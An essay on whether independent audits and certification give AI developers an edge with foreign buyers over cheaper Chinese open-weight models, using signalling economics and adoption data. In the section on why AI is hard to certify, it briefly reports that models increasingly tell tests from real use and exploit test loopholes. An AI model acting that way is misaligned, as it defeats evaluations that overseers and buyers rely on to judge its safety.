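# Does proven AI reliability win customers and partners abroad?

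## What buyers compare and what counts as proof

A ministry, bank or hospital that wants an AI system will often buy it from a company in another country, most likely the United States or China, and must decide how much to trust that company's claims about it. Some developers spend heavily on testing and let outsiders inspect their work, while others test less and either charge less or publish the system for anyone to download. People disagree about whether the extra testing and inspection wins foreign customers and partner governments that would otherwise have chosen a cheaper, less tested rival.

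The selling point of careful developers is demonstrable reliability, meaning dependable behaviour that someone other than the seller can check before the sale. If nobody outside the company can tell that a system is dependable, a buyer has no reason to pay more for it.

### Three things a foreign buyer may want

Most basically, buyers want a system that works as stated. A hospital that buys a tool for summarising patient records wants correct summaries of its own records, in its own language. This is hard to judge with AI because its performance is so uneven across tasks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes leading systems that answer expert science questions but struggle to count the objects in a picture. In October 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It came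 first of all models on one set of command-line tasks, with 67%, but scored only 34% on scientific research tasks in the same kind of environment, where the leader scored 63%. A buyer who had seen only the first result would have misjudged how well the model handled the scientific tasks.

A system is lawful if it and the uses the seller permits comply with the law that applies to the buyer and the seller. The hospital's tool could be perfectly accurate and still break the law by sending patient records to a server in a prohibited country. Data rules differ between countries, so the same system on the same servers can be lawful for one customer and unlawful for another. Aaronson (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, describes some of these differences. The European Union lets personal data flow freely only to countries whose protections it has judged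 adequate, and as of 2024 it had approved fifteen. India's 2023 law allows data to go to any country not on a restricted list. China reviews some transfers through security assessments, and foreign firms complained that they could not tell which data the rules covered.

Buyers may also want to know that the supplier will not spy on them, cut off their access or change the terms, and that the supplier's government will not make it do so. No test of the product can settle these worries, because they are about future conduct. Aaronson gives grounds for them, noting that officials use export controls to pressure other governments, and that some conclude they must rely on domestic suppliers to keep control of their data. The worry grows with the switching cost, the amount a buyer must spend to replace one supplier's product with another's. A tax office that has rebuilt its software around one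 model cannot easily switch if the price doubles.

A seller can satisfy one of these wants and fail the others, so evidence about one is weak evidence about the rest. An audit can show that a model rarely makes mistakes, but buyers can't use it to judge whether a foreign government could order the company to switch the model off, and a supplier from a closely allied country can still sell a poor product.

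### Information asymmetry and the kinds of proof

The owner of a used car may know that its gearbox slips on cold mornings, while a buyer has no way to tell. Economists call this information asymmetry, and it harms honest sellers too. Buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad ones offer a middling price, the owners of good cars decline to sell at that price, and the cars left on the market get worse. This is called adverse selection. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, expect it in AI because responsible developers spend more on safety, while less cautious ones can make similar claims at lower cost.

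The car buyer's remedy is to hire a mechanic. This is a form of verification, which means checking, by test, inspection or audit, that a product does what its seller claims. The value of verification depends mostly on who does the checking and how much they get to see.

The weakest kind of proof is the seller's own testing. Developers know their systems better than anyone, but they also want to sell them, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a launch date. Even when the seller is honest, the choice of test can decide the result. The programmer Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot's own benchmarks put the model about level with the best from the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI when it launched. Artificial Analysis at first found a similar result, with the model 3 points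 behind the leader. Four days later the firm introduced a new version of its index, and the gap grew to 12 points. The new version gives 60% of its weight to tests whose questions or answers the firm keeps private, so that developers cannot train on them. It also covers different work, so the wider gap isn't evidence that Moonshot gamed anything, but it is good evidence that buyers should ask who chose the questions.

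Buyers can run their own tests, which have the advantage of using the buyer's own work. But buyers are limited by their skill, their access and the number of cases they can try. Suppose a fault appears in one case out of a thousand. A bank that tries the system on 200 documents has an 82% chance of missing the fault (0.999^200 ≈ 0.82). If the bank then processes a million documents a year, it will meet the fault about a thousand times a year. Each buyer also has to repeat the work that earlier buyers did.

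Third-party assurance, meaning verification by a body that is neither the seller nor the buyer, avoids the repetition. Its most thorough form is a third-party audit, because the auditor sees information that the company does not publish. Brundage and colleagues sort audits of AI developers into four levels. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can mainly assess one particular system. At the highest, they could rule out any material deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues judge that the two upper levels are not yet feasible and that the best current practice reaches only the lowest. Their example is when METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk. Most outside evaluators get no more access than an ordinary user. Who pays the auditor also matters. In financial auditing, Brundage and colleagues trace failures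 such as Enron and Wirecard to auditors who earned most of their income from a few large clients.

Certification is a formal statement by a recognised body that a product or firm meets a set standard. It is usually the strongest proof a buyer can get, because the standard is defined in advance and an institution vouches for the result. Sometimes the body is a gatekeeper, meaning a regulator, insurer or procurement office whose approval a product needs before anyone can sell or use it. Certification can also be voluntary. Underwriters Laboratories, an American product-testing organisation, built its business on manufacturers who chose to pay for its approval because customers avoided goods without it. But a certificate that rests on the seller's word is worth less than a thorough audit. For the most capable AI models, standards were still nascent at the end of 2025, according to Brundage and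 colleagues, so certifiers had little to assess them against.

### Why AI is harder to certify than a machine

AI systems don't meet the assumptions that let a laboratory certify a kettle by testing a few samples against a standard. Those assumptions are that the kettles made afterwards are the same as the samples, that they all do the same job, and that they will work the same way in five years.

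A language model normally picks each piece of text partly by chance, so it can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Testers therefore repeat tasks to measure a success rate. Artificial Analysis, for example, runs every task in its main coding test three times. Someone still has to decide what success rate is acceptable for each use, such as drafting emails or reading X-rays.

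An AI system's behaviour also depends on how it is used. Brundage and colleagues point out that earlier technologies mostly entered one well-defined domain, where a regulator could learn what to look for, while AI is entering many critical sectors at once. A model's settings matter too. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the Artificial Analysis index at its highest effort setting and 35 at its lowest, which cost a tenth as much per task. If an office certified the model at the highest setting and then chose a lower one to save money, the system it used would perform quite differently from the one it approved.

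AI products keep changing. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) plots the best publicly available scores over time, and the plot includes three versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable alone between June and December 2026. Developers also alter models and the software around them between named releases. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to include the conditions under which they hold and to expire when those conditions no longer apply, backed by automatic monitoring. They would also audit the developer as a whole, since its governance and safety culture change more slowly than its models. A certificate for a firm may therefore stay useful longer than one for a model.

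Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. This problem has almost no counterpart in other machines. The nearest case is probably Volkswagen's diesel cars, which could detect an emissions test, but the company had deliberately programmed them to do so.

### The market at the end of 2026

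Foreign buyers mostly choose between closed and open-weight AI models. A closed model runs only on its developer's or a licensed host's servers, and customers reach it over the internet. The leading American models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are closed. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and run the model on their own machines. China's leading models are mostly open-weight, but some American models are too, such as Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December.

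Kimi K3.1 Pro is the strongest open-weight model. Moonshot put its weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in early November, so anyone can deploy it independently (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). The files take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 when compressed, which is too much for a single consumer machine, according to 问舟's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (2026). Most buyers will still need a data centre, but they can choose which operator's to use.

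Open weights also affect what buyers can verify. A downloaded model doesn't change until its owner replaces it, so test results from March still apply in June, while customers of a closed model have to trust the developer that the model hasn't changed. But buyers can learn little from the weights about how the developer trained the model or handles safety inside the company.

Open-weight models are some months behind closed ones, but any more exact figure depends on the test. Raschka measures the lag from the day a public closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, that gave 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Ergo. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index. The analysis *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests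 but 8 to 10 months on private ones. This matches the jump on the Artificial Analysis index and suggests that public scores overstate how well open-weight models perform.

Chinese models are much cheaper, according to a Mozilla report covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, but the price advantage is less clear at the top of the range. Kimi K3.1 Pro launched at $2 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $10 per million output tokens. Willison noted that this was half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, but it was the same price as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored 55 on the new Artificial Analysis index to Kimi's 46. List prices can also mislead, since some models use far more tokens than others to finish a job. In Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026), a July test of office work, Moonshot's previous model cost more to run than Claude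 Opus 4.8 and took nearly an hour per task.

### Older trades, and what would count as an advantage

The AI market is too young to answer the question alone, so it helps to look at aircraft, telecom equipment and weapons, which have longer records. An airliner cannot enter service until an aviation authority has approved its design with a type certificate. Under an agreement called mutual recognition, another country's authority accepts such approvals wholly or in part, so the proof can carry across borders. In telecoms, some governments have shut out a high-risk vendor, a supplier they treat as a security risk because of its ties or the law it is subject to, whatever the quality of its equipment. Weapons buyers are governments that can run serious trials, but the seller's government may set conditions on lawful use and can later withhold spare parts.

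In all of these trades, competitive advantage means more sales, a higher price or a partner that a rival without the proof would not have got. An American developer with many audit reports might win a contract from a foreign ministry, but the audits gave it no advantage if the ministry simply wanted the most capable model. Large, rich developers tend to test more and also to sell more, so testing and sales would rise together even if no customer ever read a report. Better evidence comes from cases where a buyer made proof a condition of the contract, or where similar products differed mainly in how well their sellers could prove their claims.

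Brundage and colleagues predict that developers who pass rigorous audits will gain such an advantage, especially with governments and regulated industries. They base this prediction on other sectors because, by their own account, the kind of auditing they propose did not yet exist when they wrote. They also warn that if only some companies take part, the responsible ones will pay for audits while their rivals do not.

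## The view that proven reliability wins markets

Economists have worked since 1970 on the argument that reliable sellers gain if they can offer proof that a careless rival cannot match. Brundage and colleagues apply it to AI when they predict that audited developers will win customers. In 2026 Vinh Nguyen, a former US National Security Agency official, based an export forecast on the same argument. He expects proven systems to win demanding customers and cheap Chinese systems to win mostly where price matters more.

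### How hidden quality drives out good sellers

Akerlof (1970) showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* (American slang for bad cars) that adverse selection can stop trade altogether. In his example, the quality of used cars runs evenly from 0 to 2, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner, so every car should be sold. But at a price p, only owners who value their cars at p or less will sell. The average car for sale is then worth p/2 to its owner and 3p/4 to a buyer. Buyers would overpay on average at any price, so nobody buys.

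Akerlof also described ways around the problem, including guarantees, which move the risk to the seller, and brand names, which disappointed customers can avoid next time. Both probably work less well for AI sold abroad. Dranove and Jin (2010) note in their research review, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, that warranties are uncommon for professional services because customers struggle to judge the quality even afterwards. Much of what AI systems produce, such as legal research, is similarly hard to judge, and a foreign customer might have to enforce the guarantee in another country's courts. Certification avoids both difficulties if the buyer trusts the certifier.

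Autor's lecture notes for MIT students, *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure* (2004), set out a simpler version of Akerlof's market whose proportions can be applied to AI. Suppose a foreign tax office wants software to check returns, and half the systems on the market are reliable. A reliable system is worth $2 million a year to the office and costs its seller $1.6 million to supply. An unreliable one is worth $1 million and costs $800,000. If the office can't tell them apart, it will pay at most the average, $1.5 million. The reliable seller would lose $100,000 at that price, so it stays out of the market. The office works out that only unreliable systems are left and won't pay more than $1 million.

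Now suppose the reliable seller can buy a certificate that the office trusts for $200,000. The office will pay up to $2 million for the certified system. At a price of $1.9 million, the seller makes a profit of $100,000 instead of nothing, and the office is also $100,000 better off.

The gain from a certificate depends on how many other systems on the market are unreliable. If nine systems in ten were reliable, the office would pay up to $1.9 million for a system of unknown reliability, and the reliable seller would already be making a profit. A certificate would then raise its price by only $100,000, half the certificate's cost.

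### Why proof must cost careless sellers more

The unreliable seller would also want a certificate, since having one would double the price it could charge. If it could get one for the same $200,000, every seller would have one and the office would again have to guess which sellers were reliable.

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) uses job applicants to show when proof separates good from bad. Some applicants produce 2 units of output and others produce 1, and the employer cannot tell which is which. Education level y costs the less productive applicants y and the more productive ones y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive applicants will skip education if 2 − y* is less than 1, and the more productive will get it if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold when y* is between 1 and 2. The employer then judges every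 applicant correctly, even though education in this model does not raise anyone's productivity.

In the tax office example, an unreliable seller gains up to $1 million from a certificate, so getting one has to cost that seller more than $1 million. The reliable seller can afford at most $400,000. The audit therefore has to be hard to pass, so that the unreliable seller would need to rebuild its system first. A high fee would not create this gap, because both sellers would pay the same amount.

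A certificate for having run safety tests would not distinguish careful developers from careless ones if both can afford the tests. People who defend testing because it is cheap sometimes miss this. Wilson (2024), in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, estimated that a good set of safety tests before release would cost about $235,000, or 0.12% of what Google spent on training its Gemini model. That is a good reply to the complaint that testing slows developers down, but careless developers could afford it too. Dranove and Jin describe how TRUSTe, a company that certified websites as trustworthy, did little to verify them. The certified sites turned out to be more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as the uncertified ones. Current audits of AI developers may have a milder form of the same problem, since they rely heavily on information the company supplies.

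Spence also found that signaling can leave good sellers worse off. If half the applicants are productive and nobody can prove their productivity, everyone earns the average wage of 1.5. Once education separates the two groups, productive applicants earn 2, but their education costs them y*/2. Because y* is above 1, they always end up with less than 1.5. They can gain only if the share of less productive applicants is larger than the ratio of the productive group's education cost to the other group's. For example, if proof costs a reliable seller a quarter of what it costs an unreliable one, the reliable seller can gain only when more than a quarter of sellers are unreliable.

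Spence's job-market model supports this view less than Akerlof's used-car model does, because productive applicants still find work when they can't prove their ability, while good cars disappear from the market when sellers can't prove their quality. The leading American developers are probably closer to Spence's applicants, since they already sell abroad without thorough audits. Proof would be worth more to a reliable company that foreign buyers currently refuse to consider.

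### When silence starts to look bad

Some economists think good sellers will force everyone else to offer proof. Dranove and Jin credit this argument, which economists call unravelling, to papers that Grossman and Milgrom each published in 1981. Suppose four AI systems are worth $4 million, $3 million, $2 million and $1 million to a ministry, which cannot tell them apart and will pay the average of $2.5 million. If trustworthy audits are free, the seller of the best system publishes one and gets $4 million. The other three now average $2 million, so the seller of the $3 million system publishes too. That leaves an average of $1.5 million, so the seller of the $2 million system also publishes. Only the seller of the worst system does not, and the ministry can infer that it is worth $1 million.

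The argument weakens once audits cost money. If each audit costs $600,000, the sellers of the two best systems still publish, but the seller of the $2 million system would gain only $500,000 by publishing, so it stays silent. The ministry then cannot tell which of the two silent sellers has the worse system.

The view also assumes that buyers notice the proof, understand it and draw the right conclusion when it is missing. Dranove and Jin conclude that sellers often don't disclose, even when disclosure is cheap. Before American law required nutrition labels, many makers of fattier salad dressings left the fat content off, and those with the most fat lost significant sales once they had to print it. Shoppers had evidently not assumed that a missing fat figure meant a high one. Published ratings led only 0.7% of retired federal employees to change their health plan. The ratings were worth about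 $160 a year to each person who switched, but only $1.11 when averaged over everyone.

These consumer studies may understate how government buyers would respond, because a ministry's procurement staff are paid to read audit reports. Financial markets are a better comparison. Dranove and Jin find that share prices respond to changes in bond ratings, in some studies more to bad news than to good. If AI buyers behave like investors, a good audit may do more to help a developer keep customers than to win new ones.

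Sellers may also prefer not to disclose their quality. Dranove and Jin cite a model in which two rivals both keep quiet, even though disclosure is free, because disclosing would lead them to compete harder on price. This could plausibly happen in AI, where only a handful of companies are at the frontier. Measuring quality can also distort it. After the American government began publishing ratings of nursing homes, the homes got worse on the measures that the ratings left out and did not improve significantly on the ones included.

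The best example in Dranove and Jin's review of proof winning foreign customers is the arrival of Japanese cars in the United States in the 1970s. They report the conventional wisdom that strong reviews in *Consumer Reports*, which tests products independently, were critical to the Japanese makers' success. Rising petrol prices also helped small cars, so the reviews don't fully explain that success. But the example fits Spence's condition well, because a maker of unreliable cars had no easy way to earn a good review.

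### Nguyen's case for assurance as an export advantage

Vinh Nguyen's *Assuring Intelligence* (2026), written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, starts with the example of a hospital that uses AI to decide which patients to see first. The system may handle thousands of cases well and then fail on the first one unlike its training data. If this happens at 3 a.m. with nobody checking, the error can spread before anyone intervenes, and investigators may never learn why the system made it. Nguyen argues that independent validation, incident reports and continuous monitoring would make such risks measurable, so that insurers could price them and hospital boards could defend the decision to buy.

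Nguyen expects governments to require proof of reliability in their contracts, insurers to require it in their policies, and company directors to insist on it because they fear liability. Vendors without proof would lose access to the contracts, and standards that democracies adopted together would become the norm for high-stakes uses everywhere. He thinks aviation followed this path, with foreign airlines adopting American safety standards because insurers and partners demanded them.

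Nguyen mainly predicts that markets will divide by level of assurance. Independently validated systems would command higher prices in health care, finance, critical infrastructure and the government work of democratic states. Chinese systems would succeed where regulation is limited and buyers care most about price. He argues that Chinese state certification is not credible abroad, not that Chinese systems are worse. Procurement officers, he says, cannot justify spending based on a certificate that their own stakeholders don't recognise. In October 2026, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Global Affairs Expert Webinar*, he added that buyers would have similar doubts about an evaluator based in Shenzhen, because the evaluator might be under pressure from the Chinese government.

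Nguyen offers little evidence from the AI market. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that manages users' email and calendars, spread quickly in January 2026. Within days researchers found serious security holes and over 230 malicious packages in its official registry of add-ons, and Nguyen reports that some businesses have since banned it. This is good evidence that companies will drop a product with notorious flaws, but it doesn't show that they will pay more for a certified one, because OpenClaw had no certified rival.

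Nguyen also says the United States has not built the system he describes. It has no federal body that tracks AI failures across industries, and he wants Congress to spend $50 million to $100 million a year on independent evaluation. So he is forecasting what would happen if the country acted, and he thinks it has about three years before buyers and allied regulators settle their choices. He has some interest in the outcome. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' page *Vinh Nguyen*, he is a senior technical adviser to Anthropic, which would probably benefit from such rules, and he founded a firm that advises executives on trust in AI.

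Others make similar claims about American exports. In *Cybersecurity can be America's secret weapon in the AI race*, published in CyberScoop, Wade and Manning argue that trust and security could be what most sets America apart. They say that governments and businesses prefer American cloud and security services to subsidised Chinese ones, but admit that high costs often get in the way, and they want export financing to help. This is a large concession, because buyers who prefer the trusted product but choose the cheaper one have put price first. *Verifying The Stack* (2026), by the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, also presents verification as a way to spread American AI abroad.

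*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) says the obstacle is that every country is writing different rules, so companies don't know which standards to follow or which auditors to hire. Its plan for international standards bodies uses certification and assurance to connect these rules, so that consistent requirements make trade easier. In the tax office example, an exporter with one customer in each of five countries would spend $1 million a year if each country demanded its own $200,000 certificate, but $200,000 if all five accepted the same one.

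### Whether the gatekeepers are asking

Nguyen's argument relies most on insurers and procurement offices, and so far neither has done much of what he expects. CSIS, another Washington think tank, reports in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that insurers are excluding AI risk from their policies instead of setting standards for covering it. Insurers cannot see which models their customers run, what the models are used for or whether the promised controls exist. This supports Nguyen's diagnosis, since information asymmetry keeps insurers away and better assurance might bring them back. But for now, buyers of certified systems do not seem to get the cheaper insurance he predicts.

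Armilla AI, which sells AI insurance, urges governments in *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market* to treat independent assurance as a material factor in procurement, "not a nice-to-have". Armilla has a commercial interest in saying that buyers already demand assurance, so its appeal is fairly strong evidence that most of them don't.

The certifiers' limited independence is also a problem. At the October webinar, Nguyen compared AI evaluators to Moody's, the bond-rating agency, and Underwriters Laboratories, private bodies that people trust because they are independent. Moody's is an awkward model. Dranove and Jin explain that bond issuers choose and pay the agencies that rate them, and that after the 2008 financial crisis critics blamed the agencies for overly generous ratings. Nguyen conceded that AI evaluators have limited independence because their funding and access still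 depend on the companies they test. Until that changes, a foreign ministry may doubt an American evaluator for some of the same reasons it doubts one in Shenzhen.

### When every rival has a certificate

A certificate gives a seller an edge only over rivals that don't have one. Spence described an outcome in which everybody gets the same education, so employers learn nothing from it, but nobody stops because anyone without it would earn less. Certification could end up the same way. If the tax office receives bids from many certified sellers, competition will push the price down towards $1.8 million, which just covers the cost of supplying a reliable system and certifying it.

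Nguyen can accept this, because he is mostly interested in countries. If American companies all hold certificates that allied governments accept and Chinese companies can't get them, American companies gain as a group even if none gains on the others. But it is unclear why Chinese companies couldn't get them. Nguyen's doubts are about evaluators in China, and a Chinese developer could hire an evaluator elsewhere. A laboratory in London could test an open-weight model without asking the developer. A full audit of the company would be harder to arrange, because it needs the developer's cooperation and perhaps the Chinese government's.

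Certification can also hurt reliable sellers that go without it. Creane, Jeitschko and Sim point out that when some good producers certify, the average quality of uncertified goods falls, which can push some of the remaining good producers out of the market. A small company with a sound product that can't afford an audit could therefore lose foreign customers when its larger rivals certify.

### Predictions that evidence can check

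Nguyen's boldest claim is that Chinese AI "cannot enter high-stakes applications where liability matters". A few banks or hospitals in well-regulated countries running Chinese models on their own servers would refute it. It would take many more to refute the weaker claim that assured systems have the advantage in such places. If the weaker claim is right, buyers with a lot at stake should pay more for an assured system than for an equally capable one without assurance. Contracts and insurance policies should also increasingly require independent assurance, not just a developer's own test report.

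Evidence from older trades can test the part of the argument about certifiers. If buyers rely on a certificate, they should become warier when the certifying body loses credibility, even if the product hasn't changed.

Nguyen and the disclosure research differ on who should benefit most. Nguyen expects American companies to gain, and many of them are already well known. Dranove and Jin find that ratings change buyers' choices mainly when they differ from what buyers already believed, and suggest that good reviews may especially help companies without a strong brand. If so, a favourable independent test should help a little-known or distrusted Chinese developer more than Google, much as good reviews seem to have helped Japanese car makers compete with American ones.

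## The view that price, openness and access decide

Chinese AI developers have won a large foreign following without the thorough audits that Nguyen expects buyers to demand. They charge little, and they let anyone download most of their leading models. Some people conclude that price, openness and access decide the market, because most buyers want a system that is cheap, easy to adapt and good enough for the job.

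*The Other AI Race* (Lu and Winter-Levy, 2025), an article for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, made this case about developing countries. Lu and Winter-Levy expected customers there to favour suppliers that offer dependable infrastructure, suitable applications and financing, even if their models are not the strongest. Chinese cloud companies in Southeast Asia typically charged 20 to 40% less than American ones, and Chinese state banks lent money for data centres with few explicit conditions. Alibaba's Qwen3 models reportedly covered 119 languages and dialects, while Meta's Llama 4 covered 12. The two could not tell how well Qwen3 worked in all 119, but thought even an inflated claim would show which customers Alibaba was after.

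### When a cheaper model is good enough

Suppose a delivery company wants AI to answer customers' questions. A closed model costs 5 cents per question and gets 2% of the answers wrong. A downloadable model costs 1 cent and gets 3% wrong. On every hundred questions, the cheaper model saves $4 and makes one extra mistake. If staff can fix a mistake for $2, the company should choose the cheaper model as long as its error rate is below 4%. A certificate confirming that the rate was 3% and not 3.5% would therefore be worth nothing to the company. A hospital whose mistakes cost $500 each would lose $496 per hundred questions by choosing the cheaper model, and it would pay a good deal to know the true error rates.

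This view depends on mistakes doing little harm in most of the jobs that companies give to AI, but it can hold even if buyers care about reliability.

Openness matters separately from price. A company can train a downloaded model further on its own records, while the provider of a closed model decides how far customers can adapt it. Buyers of an open model can also change hosts without changing models. In *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, Bresnick and two colleagues (2026) counted at least 16 companies outside China, including Amazon, that offer DeepSeek's latest model.

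Access can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the product. In the summer of 2026, a brief American ban cut off overseas access to Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*. An audit of Fable 5 would not have helped foreign customers during the ban. Beijing has also reportedly considered limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, but it could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

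### What the adoption figures count

Much of the evidence on adoption comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use models from nearly every company through one connection. It publishes the number of tokens each model processes. Chinese models' share rose from less than 15% to more than 54% in the year to September 2026, according to CNN's *The US wants the world to pick a side on AI* (2026).

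Chinese models still led in November. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) put the platform's traffic at 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November, up from about 7 trillion a year earlier. Six Chinese models processed 111 trillion of these and three American models 19 trillion. Those totals cover only the nine busiest models, and the rest processed about 80 trillion more. Even if all the others were American, the Chinese models would still lead by 111 trillion to 99 trillion. The four busiest models all have "Flash" in their names, a label that developers usually give to smaller and cheaper versions.

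OpenRouter's customers are unusual. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) describes them as application developers who want the option to switch models, which they can do by changing one line of code. They are the buyers most sensitive to price and capability. OpenRouter's data leaves out large enterprises with negotiated contracts and consumer products such as ChatGPT. This probably makes Chinese models look more popular than they are. But the data also leaves out companies that run downloaded models on their own servers, and many of those models are Chinese.

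Chinese models do well even among customers who could use any American model they like. Among American companies on OpenRouter, Chinese models processed about 58% of tokens in July 2026, a record and three times their share in mid-January, according to 华尔街见闻's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*.

The other main source is Hugging Face, which counts derivatives, meaning new models made by adapting an existing one. Qwen had 151,448 of them by August 2026 and Google's models had 82,506, according to the Hugging Face report that Constellation Research (2026) quotes. People were adding 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 in total. Making a derivative takes some work, so the count is better evidence of interest than downloads are, although a student's experiment counts as much as a model that a bank relies on.

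Qwen's lead is even bigger in downloads. Rai reports more than 3 billion in six months, against 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta during 2026. But The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) finds that models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads to date, and that no model released in 2026 is among the 25 most downloaded. Kimi K3.1 Pro and its rivals have far more than a billion parameters, so download totals are weak evidence of which leading models companies are choosing.

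In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) combined downloads, derivatives and market share among hosting services, and found that Chinese open models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and have pulled further ahead since. The measures have different faults, so their agreement makes it very likely that Chinese models lead among open-weight models. None of them shows who leads in AI as a whole, because the closed models that earn American companies most of their money aren't on Hugging Face.

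### Why Airbnb and DoorDash chose Chinese models

The best account of why companies choose Chinese models comes from US politicians who oppose their use. On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on a seven-month investigation. The committees took documents and briefings from the rental platform Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. These companies are foreign customers of the Chinese developers, so their choices are a fair test of what wins business abroad.

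The committees found that cost, customisation and performance close to the best were driving adoption of Chinese models, and that no American open-weight model could compete at the price and performance companies wanted. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that in the most recent independent ranking the committees looked at, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. The chairmen fear a repeat of the experience with Huawei, whose cheap telecom equipment the government later paid to remove. They had good reason to play down the Chinese models' merits, so their finding that companies choose these models on merit and price deserves some weight.

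Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had already said that Airbnb preferred Qwen to ChatGPT for customer service because Qwen was "fast and cheap" (The Wire China, 2025). The committees accept that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China.

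DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. It told the committees that it could replace most of them almost immediately, but that replacing one, which is embedded in a larger system, could take up to six months. A model that is free to download can therefore still be slow to replace once it is part of a larger system.

DoorDash also divides its work between suppliers. Its co-founder Andy Fang said in July that the company gives "lower-level work" to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and keeps Anthropic's Fable for the hardest tasks, according to 华侨网's *真香！西方巨头悄悄换上中国AI模型，物美价廉且开放权重* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times article. Fang said this was cheaper and worked much better than using Anthropic's models alone. The same article reports that Siemens uses models from China, the American labs, Nvidia and the French company Mistral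 because it wants flexibility. Because both companies use several suppliers, a survey that asked which one they had chosen would give a misleading result.

Anysphere built Composer 2, Cursor's flagship model, on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot. This became public only after an independent developer identified it. Until then, Cursor's customers could not have asked for proof that the Chinese model was reliable, because they didn't know they were using it.

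### Developers in Africa

In poorer countries, the case for price and openness is simpler. Eric Olander, editor of the China-Global South Project, a research organisation, told CNN that an inexpensive Chinese model may be more useful to developers there than a slightly better one that needs a costly subscription and a foreign cloud provider. Alibaba also sells Qwen to businesses in Africa and Southeast Asia through its own cloud service, which many of its rivals cannot match.

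*China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) describes many African developers turning to Chinese open-weight models. However, the developer of Sunflower, a multilingual Ugandan language model, first built it on China's Qwen 3 and then used Gemma, Google's open-weight family, for newer work. The smaller Gemma models cost about as much to train as Qwen 3, but they needed less computing power to run and could fit on a phone. They could also learn speech, which matters where many people cannot read.

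Munga concludes that these developers are "choosing what China offers", not choosing China, and would choose differently if American companies offered competitive products. The Sunflower case supports this, since the reasons for the change were running cost and fit, not a safety certificate or the supplier's nationality. But this is only one developer, and Munga is arguing for a change in American policy, so other African buyers may not think the same way. A ministry choosing a system for tax records, for example, may have different concerns from a developer building a language tool.

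The case also shows that a lead based on price and openness can be weak. This developer chose Qwen because it was cheap and adaptable, but switched to another free model for newer work as soon as one suited that work better.

### How big the price gap is

The size of the discount depends heavily on which models one compares. *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*, from the Shanghai university SUFE, compares DeepSeek V3.2, at $0.42 per million output tokens, with Claude Opus, at $75, a gap of more than 170 times. By April 2026, however, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25, according to Codesota's *OpenRouter trends* (2026). At that price the gap is about 60 times, and the two models still differ greatly in ability.

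Comparing the cost of doing the same work is fairer. CNBC ran one set of evaluation tasks on several models and paid $4,811 with Claude, $1,071 with DeepSeek and $948 with Kimi, about a fifth of the Claude cost, according to PixelMind AI's *Chinese Models Now Run 60% of OpenRouter Traffic* (2026). The price gap can disappear at the top of the range, where Kimi K3.1 Pro launched at the same list price as the higher-scoring GPT-6.1 Sol. Buyers who chose Kimi over Sol must have wanted something other than a lower list price, and open weights are the obvious candidate.

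*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found that a 10% lower price went with only 0.5 to 0.7% more use. This is weak evidence against the view that price decides, because the comparison is between different models. Better models tend to cost more and attract more use, which would hide the effect of price. The comparison also predates most of the surge in Chinese models.

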